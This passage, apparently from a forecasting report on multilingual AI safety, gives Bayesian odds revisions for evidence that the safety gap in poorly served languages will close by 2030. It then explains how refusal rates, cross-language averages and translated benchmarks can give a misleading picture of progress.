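The forecast gives a 10% chance that the average gap in poorly served languages will be 1 point or less at the end of 2030, which is odds of 1 to 9. New evidence multiplies the odds by how much likelier that evidence is if the gap will close than if it won't. A result that is three times as likely in the first case changes the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. The multipliers in this table are judgements:

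| Result by the end of 2027 | Multiplier | Revised chance |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model is at least 80% accurate in five poorly served languages | 3 | 25% |
| A leading developer publishes safety results for 20 languages, five of them poorly served | 2.5 | 22% |
| Automated graders catch nearly as many unsafe answers as in English in ten languages, half of them poorly served | 2 | 18% |
| A developer collects 2,000 native-speaker pairs in each of 20 poorly served languages | 1.7 | 16% |
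| The token ratio falls below 2 in ten poorly served languages | 1.2 | 12% |

Multiplying all five would exaggerate the evidence, because a company that decides to invest in Yoruba is likely to improve several of these at once. Even three of the top four results would probably justify a chance of no more than about 40%. If none of the top four has appeared by the end of 2027, the chance should fall to around 5%, and the 35% chance that the gap stays the same or widens should rise.

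### Measurements that mislead

A falling unsafe-response rate or a rising refusal rate is easy to misread when nobody has checked whether the model understands the requests. A model that understands 20% of harmful requests and helps with 40% of those has the same 8% unsafe-response rate as one that understands 90% and helps with about 9% of those.

Testers can tell such models apart by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that uses similar words and grammar. If a model answers the harmless request sensibly, it probably understood the harmful one too. Testers can then measure how often the model helps with the harmful requests it understood. This share can fall before the safety gap does, so it is a better early sign than the refusal rate.

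Averages can mislead even when they cover many languages. A model that scored 95% in 41 languages and 53% in one other would have the same 94.0% average on Global MMLU as Fable 5.1. Safety averages also usually leave out languages with less text. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate in English, French and Chinese, and plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. Progress in these languages would benefit several hundred million people, but a forecaster could infer almost nothing about Yoruba or Tigrinya from equal results in all eight.

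Old tests are a third source of false progress. Many multilingual benchmarks are translations of English ones, so a model that saw the English questions in training may score well on the Swahili versions without being safer in Swahili. The Forum notes that this kind of leak is harder to detect across languages, and recommends protected test sets that developers renew regularly.
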